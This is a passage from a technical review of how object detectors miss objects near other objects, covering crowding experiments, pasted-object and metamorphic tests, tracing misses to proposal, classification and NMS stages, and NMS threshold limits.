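Removing a real neighbour avoids pasted objects, but software must fill the hole with plausible background, which is called inpainting. This works only for neighbours that don't cover the target, because the picture doesn't show the hidden part. A suitable control is to inpaint an equally large patch of empty background at the same distance from the target.

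### Checking the edits themselves

Detectors can react to the edge of a pasted object as well as to the object itself. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever object a text prompt names, found computer-generated objects surprisingly easily. To check whether sharp edges were enough to cause a detection, the study put plain white and grey ovals into street scenes. It also used inpainted patches with no object, only pixels adapted to the surroundings. In a spacing sweep, the same shapes can be used to test whether an edge near the target suppresses its detection.

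Another check is to remove an object and put it back in the same place. *MObI* (2025) did this with a generative model for 372 objects in the nuScenes driving dataset, in both camera and lidar data. A standard detector gave the reinserted objects slightly lower scores, and in a published example the boxes of untouched objects hardly changed. If the detector misses many more targets in a tester's own reinsertion images than this suggests, the editing method is too crude for the sweep.

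Changing the background can harm detection more. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved single objects from COCO photographs onto new backgrounds and ran five detectors, including RF-DETR and a YOLO26 model. Misses rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. On the backgrounds least typical for an object, the share of objects with a well-placed box, whatever its score, fell by 22.5%, while the average score of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the score threshold would therefore recover only some of the misses.

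Different blending methods gave the same trends. Zlotnikov and colleagues also looked at unedited photographs, where misses were 29% to 66% more common in the least typical fifth of object–scene pairs than in the middle fifth. This pattern was weaker than in the edited images, so the editing may have contributed to the misses. But the unedited photographs also differ in object size and visibility, so they are a less strict comparison.

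The effect varies by detector and background. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), a seal detector stopped detecting only 42 of 660 seals (6.4%) when the background changed. It lost 31.8% on beaches but almost none in offices and cities. Borji found that detectors missed more objects in blurred images than in images with the background removed, so softening the target may matter more than changing its surroundings. Within a sweep, it is safest to keep the original background and leave the target's pixels unchanged.

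### Crowding experiments on image classifiers

The sweep's design comes from research on human vision. People often can't identify a letter in the corner of their eye when other letters are close to it, even if the letters don't overlap. Psychologists call this effect crowding and the nearby letters flankers.

In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* (2017), Volokitin, Roig and Poggio trained small convolutional networks to name a handwritten even digit. In the main experiments, the training images showed the digit alone, and the test images had a neighbouring object, called a flanker, on one or both sides. Accuracy fell as the flankers came closer, and two flankers lowered it at least as much as one.

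The effect of similarity was less clear. Odd digits interfered slightly more than handwritten characters from other alphabets, as expected if similar flankers interfere more. But printed letters interfered the most, although they resemble handwritten digits least. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this to the extra edges and bright pixels in the letter images, where about 40% of the pixels were white, compared with 20% in the other two sets. A sweep that compares neighbours of different classes should therefore match them in size and contrast.

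Another experiment used networks that receive 11 crops of each image, from a small, sharp one at the centre to a large, coarse one. Flankers impaired recognition more when the networks pooled the 11 scales after the first layer than when they kept the scales separate until the last layer, because early pooling mixes signals before later layers can use them.

Training with flankers helped only in the arrangement used for training. Networks trained with two flankers always 120 pixels from the target recognised flanked digits better than isolated ones at that spacing, but worse than isolated ones at 240 pixels. Volokitin and colleagues concluded that general robustness would require training on every possible arrangement, which is infeasible.

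Low resolution may partly explain the size of the effect. The plain network received the 1,920-pixel-wide images at 60 by 60 pixels, so a 120-pixel digit shrank to less than 4 pixels wide. The filters in the first layer covered 5 by 5 pixels, so at the closest spacing, a filter centred on the target always included part of the flanker's square.

Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019, *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*) applied the same idea to larger networks, with more control over the images. They criticised the earlier study for using small networks and for sampling the centre of the image repeatedly, which could make a network favour the most central object. The objection about sampling applies to the networks with 11 crops but not to the plain ones.

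Researchers trained three types of network to identify eight letters, each shown alone in a fixed place, and added photographs of ruins and neighbourhoods as two more classes. In the tests, they put a flanker 25 to 45 pixels from the target, centre to centre, in steps of 2 pixels and at 20 angles. They also varied the letters' size and whether each was black or white.

- **SimpleNet**, a network with five convolutional layers, identified 97% of isolated letters but at most 35% with one flanker. Distance hardly helped. By extrapolation, the flanker would have had to be 218 pixels away to do no harm, in an image 224 pixels wide.
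- **VGG-16**, with 16 layers, identified 73% of isolated letters. It was less sensitive to flankers than SimpleNet but showed the same general pattern.
- **DenseNet-121**, with 121 layers and many shortcuts between them, identified 96% of isolated letters. One flanker reduced its accuracy only modestly, and distant flankers did almost no harm.

The networks recognised black letters no worse with black flankers than with white ones, so this test found no clear effect of similarity. They also did not tend to report the flanker's identity instead of the target's. Contrary to expectation, accuracy fell in two runs as the flankers moved further away, and in another run a flanker in most positions improved accuracy. Lonnqvist and colleagues recommend training and testing a network several times and averaging the results. This advice also applies to a spacing sweep when the tester can retrain the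 detector.

These percentages don't carry over to detectors. A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so two letters compete for it, whereas a detector has many prediction slots and can report both. The classifiers had also never been given an image with two letters, so any unfamiliar mark, letter or not, might have disturbed them. Detectors train on scenes full of objects. The method does carry over, as does the finding that a neighbour can change the result without hiding a single pixel. Detectors build on similar convolutional layers, so they may mix signals in the same way, but only a test on detectors can show how often this makes them miss an object.

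### Pasted objects that change detections elsewhere

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at various places in a picture of a living room. In some positions, the detector missed the elephant or called it a chair. More surprisingly, it also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and relabelled a chair as a couch.

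To measure this, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. At each position, they paired the new boxes with the original ones of the same class and calculated a score:

S = (sum of the IoUs of the pairs) / max(new boxes − 1, original boxes)

Subtracting 1 allows for the pasted object's own box. If nothing else changes, S is 1. The table shows the share of positions where S fell below a threshold:

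| Positions included | S below 0.5 | S below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no original box | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the strong effects therefore involved some covering, but a few per cent of positions changed the output without any covering. The first threshold is lenient, because S is still 0.8 if the detector loses one of five objects and leaves the other four boxes unchanged. The second threshold also counts small shifts in the boxes. Neither column gives the probability that a particular object disappears.

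Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that features from neighbouring pixels interfere with those of the object. In one image, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label, but blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box as well corrected it. When they then put random noise outside the box, the label changed to "dog". They also describe how an effect could spread through NMS. If the pasted object suppresses one box, a second box that NMS had removed because of the first can return.

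Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their edited images are unrealistic, because pasting creates abrupt edges unlike those in the training images and elephants rarely appear with books. To avoid such unusual pairings, they copied objects to another place within the same photograph, and detections still changed. They didn't paste a blank shape as a control, so the abrupt edges may still explain the changes.

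Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, avoided pasted edges by generating whole scenes with an image model. They measured how typical a pair of classes a and b is from how often the two appear in the same COCO image:

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p is the share of images that contain the class or the pair. The value is 0 for classes that occur independently and 1 for classes that always occur together. Each scene contained a main object and zero to five others, which were either all typical or all atypical companions. The prompts specified that every object should be fully visible.

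For the detector Co-DINO, AP fell from 90.8 with no companions to 85.5 with four typical ones. With atypical companions, it fell from 87.9 to 77.3. Adding objects therefore lowered accuracy even in familiar combinations, and unusual combinations roughly doubled the loss. However, each scene is a new image, so these are not matched pairs. AP also covers all the objects in a scene, not only the main one.

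To check the images, Gairola and colleagues asked people to list what they could identify in an earlier version of the benchmark. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone and in 97.3% of scenes where it was placed with objects that never appear with it in COCO. A classifier's score fell from 98.0% to 67.0% between the same two kinds of scene. The objects were therefore recognisable to people, but this check did not include the detectors.

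They also tried pasting random objects into Co-DINO's training images, which resembles training with flankers but uses varied positions. This raised the model's average AP on the atypical generated scenes from 81.9 to 86.3, but on real photographs with atypical companions AP rose only from 44.0 to 44.2. Varied training can thus help with more than one arrangement, but most of the gain here was on artificial images.

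### Metamorphic testing

In metamorphic testing, software engineers use the same before-and-after logic to test programs whose correct output is unknown. They define a relation that should hold between the outputs for two related inputs, and treat every violation as a failure. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives a medical example. If a program finds certain lesions in an image, it should still find all of them after someone adds an independent region to the image.

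The method needs no annotations because it uses the detector's output on the first image as the reference. It therefore can't reveal an object that the detector misses in both images, or two neighbours that it merges in both. If the first output contains a false positive that disappears in the second, the test records a failure even though the output has improved.

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) tests eight detectors, including four commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The program takes a photograph, picks a similar-looking cut-out of an object class already present, resizes it to match, and pastes it where it overlaps nothing. It then ignores the new object's box and compares the remaining boxes with the original output.

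The program reported failures in 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1%. This overstates how often an insertion causes a failure, because after each failure the program moved the pasted object towards the middle of the scene and counted the new image only if the failure persisted. Without these 9,386 additional images, the rate is 28,959 of 282,820, or 10.2%. Many images also share the same 500 backgrounds, so they are not independent tests.

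A smaller experiment on 50 photographs is more informative about neighbours. Wang and Su pasted a bird either at random or close to an existing object, again without overlap. In 14,850 images per method, random placement caused 1,454 failures (9.8%) and close placement caused 2,529 (17.0%). All eight detectors failed more often with close placement. This is good evidence that proximity affects detectors as well as classifiers, although pasting a blank shape instead of the bird might have produced part of the difference.

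A test that ignores the pasted object's box can miss a merge, because a single box around an elephant and a small pasted bird still matches the original elephant box. To catch merges, the test should also require the pasted object to have its own box.

The lidar version adds points instead of objects. In 2018, researchers tested the obstacle detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, on frames that normally contained over 100,000 lidar points. They scattered a few random points outside the drivable area, where the software should discard them, and checked whether the number of detected obstacles fell:

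| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 335 |

Adding 10 points to one frame made a pedestrian disappear from the output. Baidu's team confirmed that such errors could occur. The test compared only the number of obstacles, so it missed every case where the software lost one obstacle and falsely detected another. A tester who repeats it should also run each unchanged frame twice, to measure how much the output varies without edits.

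*On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) later tested five lidar models, including one from Apollo, and found that removing just two points could noticeably reduce detection performance. These tests show that detectors are generally sensitive to small changes, but they don't show that neighbouring objects affect detection, because the changes involve only stray points.

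### When a confident detection belongs to the neighbour

A sweep that records only scores can overlook a lost target. Yuanzhi He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, placed a food item, such as a soup can, in a simulated scene and put 3 to 12 similar items between it and the camera. The simulator supplied the exact number of visible target pixels, and the target counted as visible if there were at least 40. Each column in the table covers 75 scenes:

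| Items in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the target visible | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Grounding DINO, average confidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Scenes where it reported the target | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

With 12 items, Grounding DINO still reported the target in nearly every scene, but its confident boxes were on the other items, and none had an IoU above 0.5 with the target. OWLv2, another text-prompted detector, and SAM 3, a segmentation model that accepts text prompts, gave lower scores as the target disappeared. Like Grounding DINO, they located the target in every confident detection with 3 items and in none with 12.

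The main problem arises when a robot or tester takes the high score for a box on another soup can as evidence that the intended can is in view. The box itself is not wrong if the prompt only asks for soup cans. No detector can locate an object with almost no visible pixels, so missing the intended can matters less.

Grounding DINO also had trouble when nothing hid the target. With 3 items, only 29% of its confident boxes were on the target, because the box tended to enclose the whole cluster, which is a merged detection. The test examined only the highest-scoring box in each scene, so it doesn't show whether lower-scoring boxes separated the items.

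To remove the occlusion, Yuanzhi He used a second layout with the same numbers of items arranged in a ring around the target, which stayed visible in all but one scene. As the ring filled up, the share of scenes where Grounding DINO reported the target fell from 100% to about 40%. This is a crowding effect without hidden pixels in a current type of detector. The experiment varied the number of neighbours rather than the gap and had no blank-shape control, so it can't replace a spacing sweep.

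The mismatch between score and location also appeared in real video. In 138 frames where a tracked object's visible area had shrunk to less than 30% of its usual size, Grounding DINO returned a box for the object in 99% of them, and 94% of those boxes were off target. Similar objects nearby can't explain all of these errors, because 99 of these frames came from clips with a single object, and the box was on target in only 8% of those 99.

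## Tracing a missed object to the stage that lost it

A spacing sweep can show that a neighbour made a detector miss an object, but not which step lost it. The detector may never have placed a box on the object, may have scored a good box too low, or may have deleted a good box as a duplicate. These faults need different repairs, and Miller and colleagues wrote an algorithm that distinguishes them. It uses boxes that a detector normally discards, so the tester needs access to the detector's intermediate outputs, which closed commercial services rarely provide.

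### Four questions about one missed object

The algorithm takes as input the true box and class of one missed object, every proposal, the refined box that the detector made from each proposal, and each refined box's score for every class. A box fits the object if their IoU is at least 0.5, and a score is high enough if it is at least 0.3.

1. Does any refined box fit the object? If not, go to question 4.
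2. Does any box that fits score high enough for the right class? If so, the detector had a correct detection and then removed it. Miller and colleagues call this *classifier calibration*.
3. Does any box that fits score high enough for another class? If so, the mechanism is *interclass classification*. If not, the detector took the object for background, which is *background classification*.
4. Does any proposal fit the object? If so, the refinement step moved the box away from it, and the mechanism is *regressor*. If not, it is *proposal process*.

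The name "classifier calibration" fits because NMS keeps the best-placed of several overlapping boxes only if that box also has the highest score.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian whose true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. The nearest proposal is 10 pixels too far to the right, which gives an IoU of 0.60. Refinement reduces the error to 5 pixels and raises the IoU to 0.78, so a refined box fits. Its score for "pedestrian" is only 0.22, and its highest score for any other class is 0.12, for "bicycle". The mechanism is therefore background classification. Changing a few of these invented numbers produces the other four:

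| Best proposal, IoU | Best refined box, IoU | Pedestrian score | Bicycle score | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.12 | background classification |
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.41 | interclass classification |
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.12 | classifier calibration |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | not used | not used | regressor |
| 0.33 | 0.45 | not used | not used | proposal process |

In the third row, the detector produced the good box but also one 17 pixels too far to the right, with a score of 0.80. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.54, so NMS deletes the good one. The box it keeps has an IoU of only 0.40 with the pedestrian, which is too low to count as a match.

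Assigning each miss exactly one mechanism can hide a second fault. In the last row, the classifier never received a suitable region, so the trace doesn't show whether it would have recognised the pedestrian. In a two-stage detector, the tester can find out by adding the true box to the proposals and reading the classifier's score for it.

The five mechanisms don't include the backbone because it doesn't locate or classify objects itself. If the backbone mixes the features of two neighbouring objects, the classifier may reject a well-placed box, and the miss is then recorded as background classification. The trace shows where the loss becomes visible, which may be later than the step that caused it.

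### Results for two older detectors

Miller and colleagues traced the misses of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on COCO, on low-light photographs (ExDark), and on two sets of images taken by robots. The table gives the results for the photographs, with the last five columns as percentages of all misses:

| Images and detector | Objects missed | Proposal process | Regressor | Background | Interclass | Calibration |
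|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 28.8% | 20.0 | 2.5 | 58.2 | 12.2 | 7.1 |
| COCO, RetinaNet | 32.7% | 5.9 | 0.1 | 77.9 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| ExDark, Faster R-CNN | 28.4% | 7.1 | 2.3 | 54.0 | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| ExDark, RetinaNet | 30.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 20.4 | 12.7 |

The paper reports a miss rate of 28.8% for Faster R-CNN on COCO in its main results, but 30.0% with the same backbone in its comparison of backbones, which is the source of the shares above. The published count of 10,464 misses among 36,335 objects matches the lower figure.

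On COCO, most missed objects had a well-placed box that the classifier scored as background. Another fifth of Faster R-CNN's misses occurred earlier, at the proposal step. RetinaNet, which scores every anchor, lost few objects before classification and had more scored as background. Two larger backbones changed each share by less than two percentage points. All three backbones were convolutional, so these results don't show how a vision transformer would affect the shares.

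The results differed on the robot images. In iCubWorld, where a person turned books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot, both detectors missed objects mostly by confusing one class with another (about 56% and 64% of misses). In images from robots exploring tunnels and caves, background classification accounted for 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. A developer who relied on the COCO shares could work on the wrong component, so a tester should run the trace on images from the intended use.

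The trace also explains why TIDE, which sorts errors by the final output alone, can point to the wrong component. On COCO, TIDE assigned 41.6% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 39.5% of RetinaNet's to its categories for badly placed boxes, although the regressor caused only 2.5% and 0.1% of them. In the pedestrian example, suppression removes the good box and only the box with an IoU of 0.40 reaches the output, so TIDE reports a localisation error. The same happens if a good box scores too low and a worse one passes the threshold.

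The shares give a lower limit on these cases. In RetinaNet, the proposal and regressor mechanisms together cause 6.0% of misses. Even if TIDE placed all of these in its localisation categories, the classifier would still cause the other 33.5 of the 39.5 percentage points, or 85%. The same calculation for Faster R-CNN gives at least 46%, and Miller and colleagues found the actual figure to be more than half.

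They also suggest using the proposal network as a warning system, because it had proposed a suitable region in every case of background classification. But this result follows from the definition, since a miss counts as background classification only if a refined box fits the object. Most of the 1,000 proposals in an image contain no object, so a useful warning would need a strict threshold on the proposal score.

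### A newer detector, and the effect of the score threshold

Sadoun, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *SparseVoxelDet*, broke down the misses of a drone detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures. At a score threshold of 0.25, the detector found 106,767 of 121,982 annotated drones and missed 15,215:

| Cause | Missed drones | Share |
|---|---|---|
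| A well-placed box scored too low | 10,285 | 67.6% |
| A box scored high enough but had an IoU below 0.5 | 3,304 | 21.7% |
| NMS deleted a correct box | 1,319 | 8.7% |
| No candidate box overlapped the drone | 302 | 2.0% |
| Another box outranked a correct one | 5 | under 0.1% |

The detector may not have caused the misses of the 302 drones without a candidate, because the input contained no events inside any of their boxes. Each of 302 detected drones chosen for comparison had at least 14 active pixels. When Sadoun and colleagues included neighbouring frames, 166 of the missed drones' boxes were still empty. A tester should therefore check the input before attributing a miss to the proposal step.

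Low scores again cause about two-thirds of the misses, but the categories don't correspond exactly to the five mechanisms. A missed drone can have both a well-placed box with a low score and a badly placed box with a high one, and a fixed order of priority determines which cause is recorded. The detector also recognises only one class, so it can't confuse classes.

Lowering the threshold recovers only some of the low-scoring drones and adds many false positives. At 0.10, recall rises from 0.875 to 0.915 and precision falls from 0.854 to 0.651. By these figures, the detector finds about 4,800 more drones, but its false positives rise from 18,286 to about 60,000.

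The score threshold also changes the apparent causes of misses. In *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, Lee, Lee and Kang (2026) tested RT-DETR, a query-based detector, on COCO. It missed 11,206 objects at a threshold of 0.3, 17,184 at 0.5 and 22,606 at 0.7. The 11,400 extra misses at 0.7 had matching boxes with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. A trace at 0.7 would therefore attribute at least half of all misses to low scores, even though the network is the same.

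Using the same score threshold before and after a change can make a remedy look better than it is. Lee and colleagues added a module that uses coarse feature maps to adjust finer ones. At a threshold of 0.5, misses fell by 3,133, but false positives rose from 4,930 to 11,285. When they gave each version the threshold that best balanced its precision and recall, misses fell by only 246. Most of the reduction at 0.5 came from a general rise in scores, so a tester should compare traces at each version's own best threshold.

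### Repeating the trace on close pairs

None of these breakdowns separates objects with close neighbours from isolated ones, so none describes misses in crowds. The drone images contain only one or two drones each. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet are also old designs, from 2015 and 2017.

Miller, Goode and colleagues (2022) sorted misses by object size in *Why Object Detectors Fail*. Proposal failures mostly affected small objects, while confusion between classes was linked to larger ones. The confusion may arise because a large box often contains other objects, such as the chairs and cups in a table's box, so the classifier receives features of several classes. They did not test this explanation.

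The original algorithm would give misleading results on close pairs, because it doesn't check which person a box belongs to. Suppose two people's boxes are 40 pixels wide and their centres are 10 pixels apart. The boxes have an IoU of 0.6 with each other, so a correct box for one person also counts as a match for the other. Even if the network never produced a box for the second person, the algorithm still reports that a correct detection was removed.

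Merged boxes cause the same mistake at larger distances. As long as the two true boxes overlap, one box around both people fits each of them, and the evaluation counts only one person as missed. The algorithm then finds a high-scoring box that fits the missed person and attributes the miss to classifier calibration, although NMS deleted nothing.

A version for close pairs could work as follows:

1. Group the annotated people by the distance to their nearest neighbour, measured in box widths. Choose isolated people of similar size and visibility for comparison.
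2. Save every proposal, refined box and score. For each box that NMS deletes, also record which box caused the deletion.
3. Assign each box to the person it overlaps most, but only if its IoU with that person is at least 0.10 higher than with anyone else. This is the margin that He and colleagues used to trace people through crowd videos.
4. Ask the four questions about each missed person, using only that person's own boxes.
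5. If NMS deleted a correct box, check whether the box that caused the deletion belonged to the same person, belonged to the neighbour, or covered both.
6. If the person had no box that fitted, check whether one of the unassigned boxes covers both people. If so, record a merge.

Step 5 matters because the repair depends on which box caused the deletion. If it was a badly placed box for the same person, the scores are wrong. If it was the neighbour's correct box, both scores may be right, and the problem is the overlap rule of NMS.

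The results should include the number of misses per 100 people from each cause, as well as each cause's share of all misses. Suppose the detector misses 10 of 100 isolated people, 6 of them because the classifier labeled them as background. Among 100 people in close pairs, it misses 20, again including 6 labeled as background. The share of misses caused by background classification falls from 60% to 30%, although the classifier rejected the same number of people.

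This breakdown needs a crowded dataset such as CrowdHuman. In Chu and colleagues' CityPersons test, the detector missed 44 heavily overlapped people, which is too few to divide among five or six causes.

A spacing sweep gives clearer evidence because the tester can trace the same target with and without its neighbour. If adding the neighbour lowers the score of the target's box from 0.80 to 0.25, the loss happens at or before the classifier. If the score stays at 0.80 but the box disappears, duplicate removal discarded it.

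### Adapting the trace to query-based detectors

Miller and colleagues left transformer-based detectors for later work. The first three questions apply, with few changes, to the outputs of DETR's queries. The fourth does not apply to the original DETR, which has no proposals. For variants that select starting boxes from image features, the tester can apply the fourth question to those boxes.

Duplicate removal is harder to trace because these models usually have no NMS step. *DS-Det* (2025) explains that self-attention compares the queries with one another and lowers the scores of redundant boxes. If the network wrongly treats a second person as a duplicate, that person's query ends with a low score. Someone applying the original questions would then attribute the miss to background classification.

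The tester can find where a query's score fell by following it through the decoder, which refines the queries layer by layer. Models like those described in *MDS-DETR* (2026) have class and box outputs at every decoder layer, which the tester can read directly. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) instead applies the final output step to the earlier layers. This works because each layer adds a correction to the vector it receives, which keeps the vectors in a similar form.

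Suppose a query's box has an IoU of 0.8 with the missed person in every decoder layer, but its score falls from 0.6 in the third layer to 0.1 in the sixth. The decoder had a usable detection in the third layer and later suppressed it. If the score never exceeds 0.1, the network probably never recognised the person. A falling score doesn't prove that the decoder suppressed the detection as a duplicate, because later layers may have lowered the score based on other evidence.

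In these models, a well-placed box with a low score is weak evidence of which stage lost the object. Park and colleagues found that usually one query per object receives a realistic score, while others keep fairly accurate boxes with scores near zero. *Dense Object Detection Based on De-homogenized Queries* (2025) traces this pattern to training, which raises the score of the query matched to an object and lowers the score of a similar query nearby. When two people stand close together, the query for each person should keep a high score, so the network has to distinguish two queries on one person from two queries on two people.

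Park and colleagues expect overlapping objects of similar appearance to make the matching less certain, and they derive the best score for a query under such uncertainty. If the query has a probability P of being matched to an object during training, the score that minimises its expected loss is:

score = P / (P + w(1 − P))

Here *w* is the weight of the "no object" label, for example 0.1. If two queries are equally likely to be matched to one object, P is 0.5 and the best score for each is 0.91. Both would pass a threshold of 0.3, producing a duplicate instead of a miss. The score falls below 0.3 only if P is less than about 0.04. The derivation covers a single object, and the evidence for crowded scenes consists of example images, so there is little reason to think this kind of uncertainty causes missed neighbours.

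Another method reconstructs the input image from the vectors at successive stages. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) applies it to DETR, and in its examples an undetected bicycle and some potted plants fade gradually from one stage's reconstruction to the next. Some objects may therefore not be lost at any single stage.

### Damaging one component at a time

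Tracing shows where a detection disappears, but not whether a particular component caused the loss. An ablation tests this by disabling part of the component and measuring the effect. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) ablated components of three trained query-based detectors. It set 5% to 50% of a component's values to zero at random, and repeated each test 100 times with different selections.

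They measured box placement with generalised IoU, which also reflects how far apart two boxes are when they don't overlap. For classification they used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The table shows the effect on the original DETR of removing half the values, in percentage points:

| Component | What it does | Box placement | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | exchanges information between image positions | −39 | −29 |
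| Decoder cross-attention | brings image information into the queries | −26 | lower |
| Query vectors | give the decoder its starting points | −9 | about −5 |
| Decoder self-attention | exchanges information between queries | almost unchanged | slightly higher |

The last row shows that DETR can still place and classify matched boxes when self-attention between queries is damaged. It does not show that DETR can still tell duplicates from neighbours, because Hütten and colleagues paired predictions with annotated objects and excluded unmatched detections before they calculated the F1 score. Extra boxes and many misses therefore had no effect on the score, so the result does not necessarily contradict the claim that self-attention between queries removes duplicates.

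The newer models were less sensitive to damage. In Deformable DETR, damaging encoder self-attention had about half as much effect as in DETR. In DINO, a later variant, removing all the learned content of the queries left box placement almost unchanged and raised the F1 score by 1.15 points. Damaging 30% of the attention weights in any single layer of DINO also had almost no effect, probably because other layers hold similar information. A component can therefore contribute to an error even if damaging it alone changes little.

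A tester could repeat the ablation and count misses, merges and duplicates separately for close pairs and isolated people. If ablating decoder self-attention mainly adds duplicates around isolated people and recovers missed people in close pairs, self-attention was probably suppressing some real neighbours. If misses rise equally in both groups, the ablation probably just weakened the detector overall.

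## Testing duplicate removal and the limit of one object per prediction slot

Duplicate removal caused fewer than one in seven misses in the published traces, but none of the traces included separate results for objects close together, whose boxes non-maximum suppression (NMS) is most likely to delete. A tester can calculate in advance which of these objects are at risk, because NMS uses only the class, score and position of each box.

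### How greedy NMS works

The usual version of NMS is greedy, which means that it never revises a decision. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Sort the boxes by score.
2. Move the highest-scoring box to the final list.
3. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with that box is above a threshold T.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes remain.

In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a simple face detector scored sixty overlapping windows above the detection threshold. NMS reduced them to two, one exactly on a face's centre and the other within a couple of pixels of a face's centre.

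The method assumes that two boxes with a large overlap show the same object. To see when this fails, suppose two people have boxes of width w and height h, and one box lies a distance d to the right of the other, with d less than w. The boxes share a strip of width w − d. Together they cover 2wh − (w − d)h, which equals (w + d)h. Therefore:

IoU = (w − d)h / ((w + d)h) = (w − d) / (w + d)

Even if the detector outputs both boxes perfectly, NMS deletes the lower-scoring one when their IoU exceeds T, which happens when d is less than w(1 − T)/(1 + T). At T = 0.5, this limit is a third of the box width. Any vertical shift or difference in size lowers the IoU, so the people must be even closer together for NMS to delete a correct box.

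A merged box can do damage at larger distances. As in the matching calculation, one box around both people has an IoU of w/(w + d) with each correct box. If the merged box has the highest score, NMS deletes both correct boxes when d is less than w(1 − T)/T. The table gives both limits in box widths:

| NMS threshold | A correct box deletes the neighbour's box below | A merged box deletes both correct boxes below |
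|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

In a spacing sweep, two correct boxes that are 0.75 box widths apart have an IoU of only 0.14, so NMS can't remove either one because of the other at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the target disappears at that distance, the cause is a badly placed or merged box, or a step before NMS.

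### Why no single threshold works

Suppose a person's box is 40 pixels wide and has a score of 0.9. The detector also outputs a duplicate 10 pixels to the left, with a score of 0.8, and a correct box for a second person 10 pixels to the right, with a score of 0.7. Both have an IoU of 0.6 with the first box. Any IoU threshold below 0.6 deletes both, so the detector misses the second person, while a threshold of 0.6 or more keeps the duplicate as a false positive along with the correct box. Lin and colleagues point out that overlap alone can't distinguish a duplicate from a neighbour.

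The best threshold for a whole dataset is therefore a compromise. In the CrowdHuman sweep by Chu and colleagues, AP peaked at a threshold of 0.6. It fell to 72.3 at 0.3, where NMS removed too many correct detections, and to 82.8 at 0.8, where it left too many duplicates.

### Comparing recall before and after NMS

A threshold sweep shows how much of the loss is due to NMS:

1. Group the annotated people by their highest IoU with another person, and include a group of isolated people.
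2. Run the network once and save every box that passes the deployed score threshold.
3. Count the people who have a box of their own before NMS. Use the ownership rule from the tracing test, so that one box can't count for two people.
4. Apply NMS to the same saved boxes at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. At each threshold, count the people who still have their own box, the duplicates and the other false positives.
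5. List which people each change of threshold gains and loses.

Suppose 170 of 200 people in close pairs have their own box before NMS, and 130 still have one after NMS with a threshold of 0.5. NMS lost 40 people, and earlier steps lost 30. If raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves 158 people with a box but increases the number of duplicates around isolated people from 5 to 60, the tester has to decide whether the missed people or the duplicates do more harm.

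If duplicate removal is deleting correct boxes, missed detections should be concentrated among objects less than 0.33 box widths apart at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and less than 0.18 apart at 0.7. Missed detections that stay the same at every threshold have another cause.

The fifth step matters because a total can stay nearly the same even when many individual detections are gained and lost. In *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, Zhou and Jia (2026) left a trained Faster R-CNN unchanged and tried different ways of selecting from up to 1,000 candidate boxes per image. For one method, they trained a small classifier to predict whether each box fits a person, using the box's class scores, shape, position, and agreement with the detector's normal output.

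On 319 CrowdHuman images with 7,246 people, the normal output found 5,684 people and the new method found 6,004. The new method found 430 people that the normal output missed, but missed 110 that the normal output found. Unmatched boxes rose only from 1,342 to 1,366. A second classifier with different inputs found almost the same number of people, 6,002, but each classifier found more than 150 that the other missed.

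These results show that the discarded boxes contained usable detections, but not how many of those detections NMS had deleted, because the new method also used a different score threshold and the paper doesn't report close pairs separately. Ordinary NMS at 0.4 with a newly chosen score threshold already found 5,802 people. The classifier added about 6 milliseconds per image to the original 89. On a different set of photographs, it found 933 people compared with 942 in the normal output, so the gain doesn't carry over to every source of images.

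### Variants of NMS

Since crowded places need a higher threshold than empty ones, Zhao and colleagues let it vary within the image. Their network predicts how densely objects are packed at each position, and box i gets the threshold

Tᵢ = 0.5 + 0.3 fᵢ

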